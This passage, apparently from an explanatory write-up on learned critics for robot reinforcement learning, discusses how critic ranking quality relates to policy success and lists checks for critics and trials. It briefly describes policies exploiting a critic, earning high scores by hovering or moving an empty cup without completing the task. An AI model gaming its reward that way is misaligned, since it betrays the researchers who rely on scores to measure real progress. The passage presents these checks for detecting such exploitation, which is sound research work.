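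Across the 15 combinations of critic and task, ranking quality (Kendall's tau) correlated with policy success at r = 0.40 (p = 0.139), and accuracy at detecting success correlated with it at r = 0.24 (p = 0.391). With only 15 cases, the true value behind the 0.40 could be anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.76, so the study doesn't show that ranking quality is unimportant. The researchers had also used the same 250 runs to choose the best version of each adapted critic, which left few poor critics in the comparison and can make a correlation look weaker. The critic that failed on the cups did score poorly on the offline test, and it was the only one with both a poor score and a poor policy.

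### Checks before and during training

The cup failure suggests an easy first check, which is to score videos of the starting scene in which the robot does nothing. These scores should be near the bottom of the range for every task and every arrangement of objects. The researcher can then score videos in which the robot moves but makes no progress, such as by hovering over the object or moving an empty cup. If any of these behaviors score as well as a real attempt, a policy trained with reinforcement learning may well learn them.

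A critic used to select or weight demonstrations should outperform ranking by duration alone, a random selection of the same size, and training on all the data. A critic that doesn't outperform ranking by duration may have learned only duration. If it outperforms the random selection but not the full dataset, it ranks demonstrations usefully but discards too many. When researchers add labelled data to a critic's training set, they should keep the number of training steps fixed in at least one run, so that they can tell whether more data or longer training caused any change.

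During reinforcement learning, researchers should regularly watch the highest-scoring attempts, since behaviour that the critic overrates will be concentrated there. If the average score keeps rising while the success rate stays flat or falls, the policy is exploiting the critic. Researchers can then stop training, label the overrated attempts as poor and retrain the critic on them.

Finally, comparing the trained policies requires enough trials to detect a difference in success rate. Twenty trials per policy can reliably reveal only gaps of around 40 percentage points, such as the large drop in success on the cups. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from 73.3% would take about 190 trials per policy.
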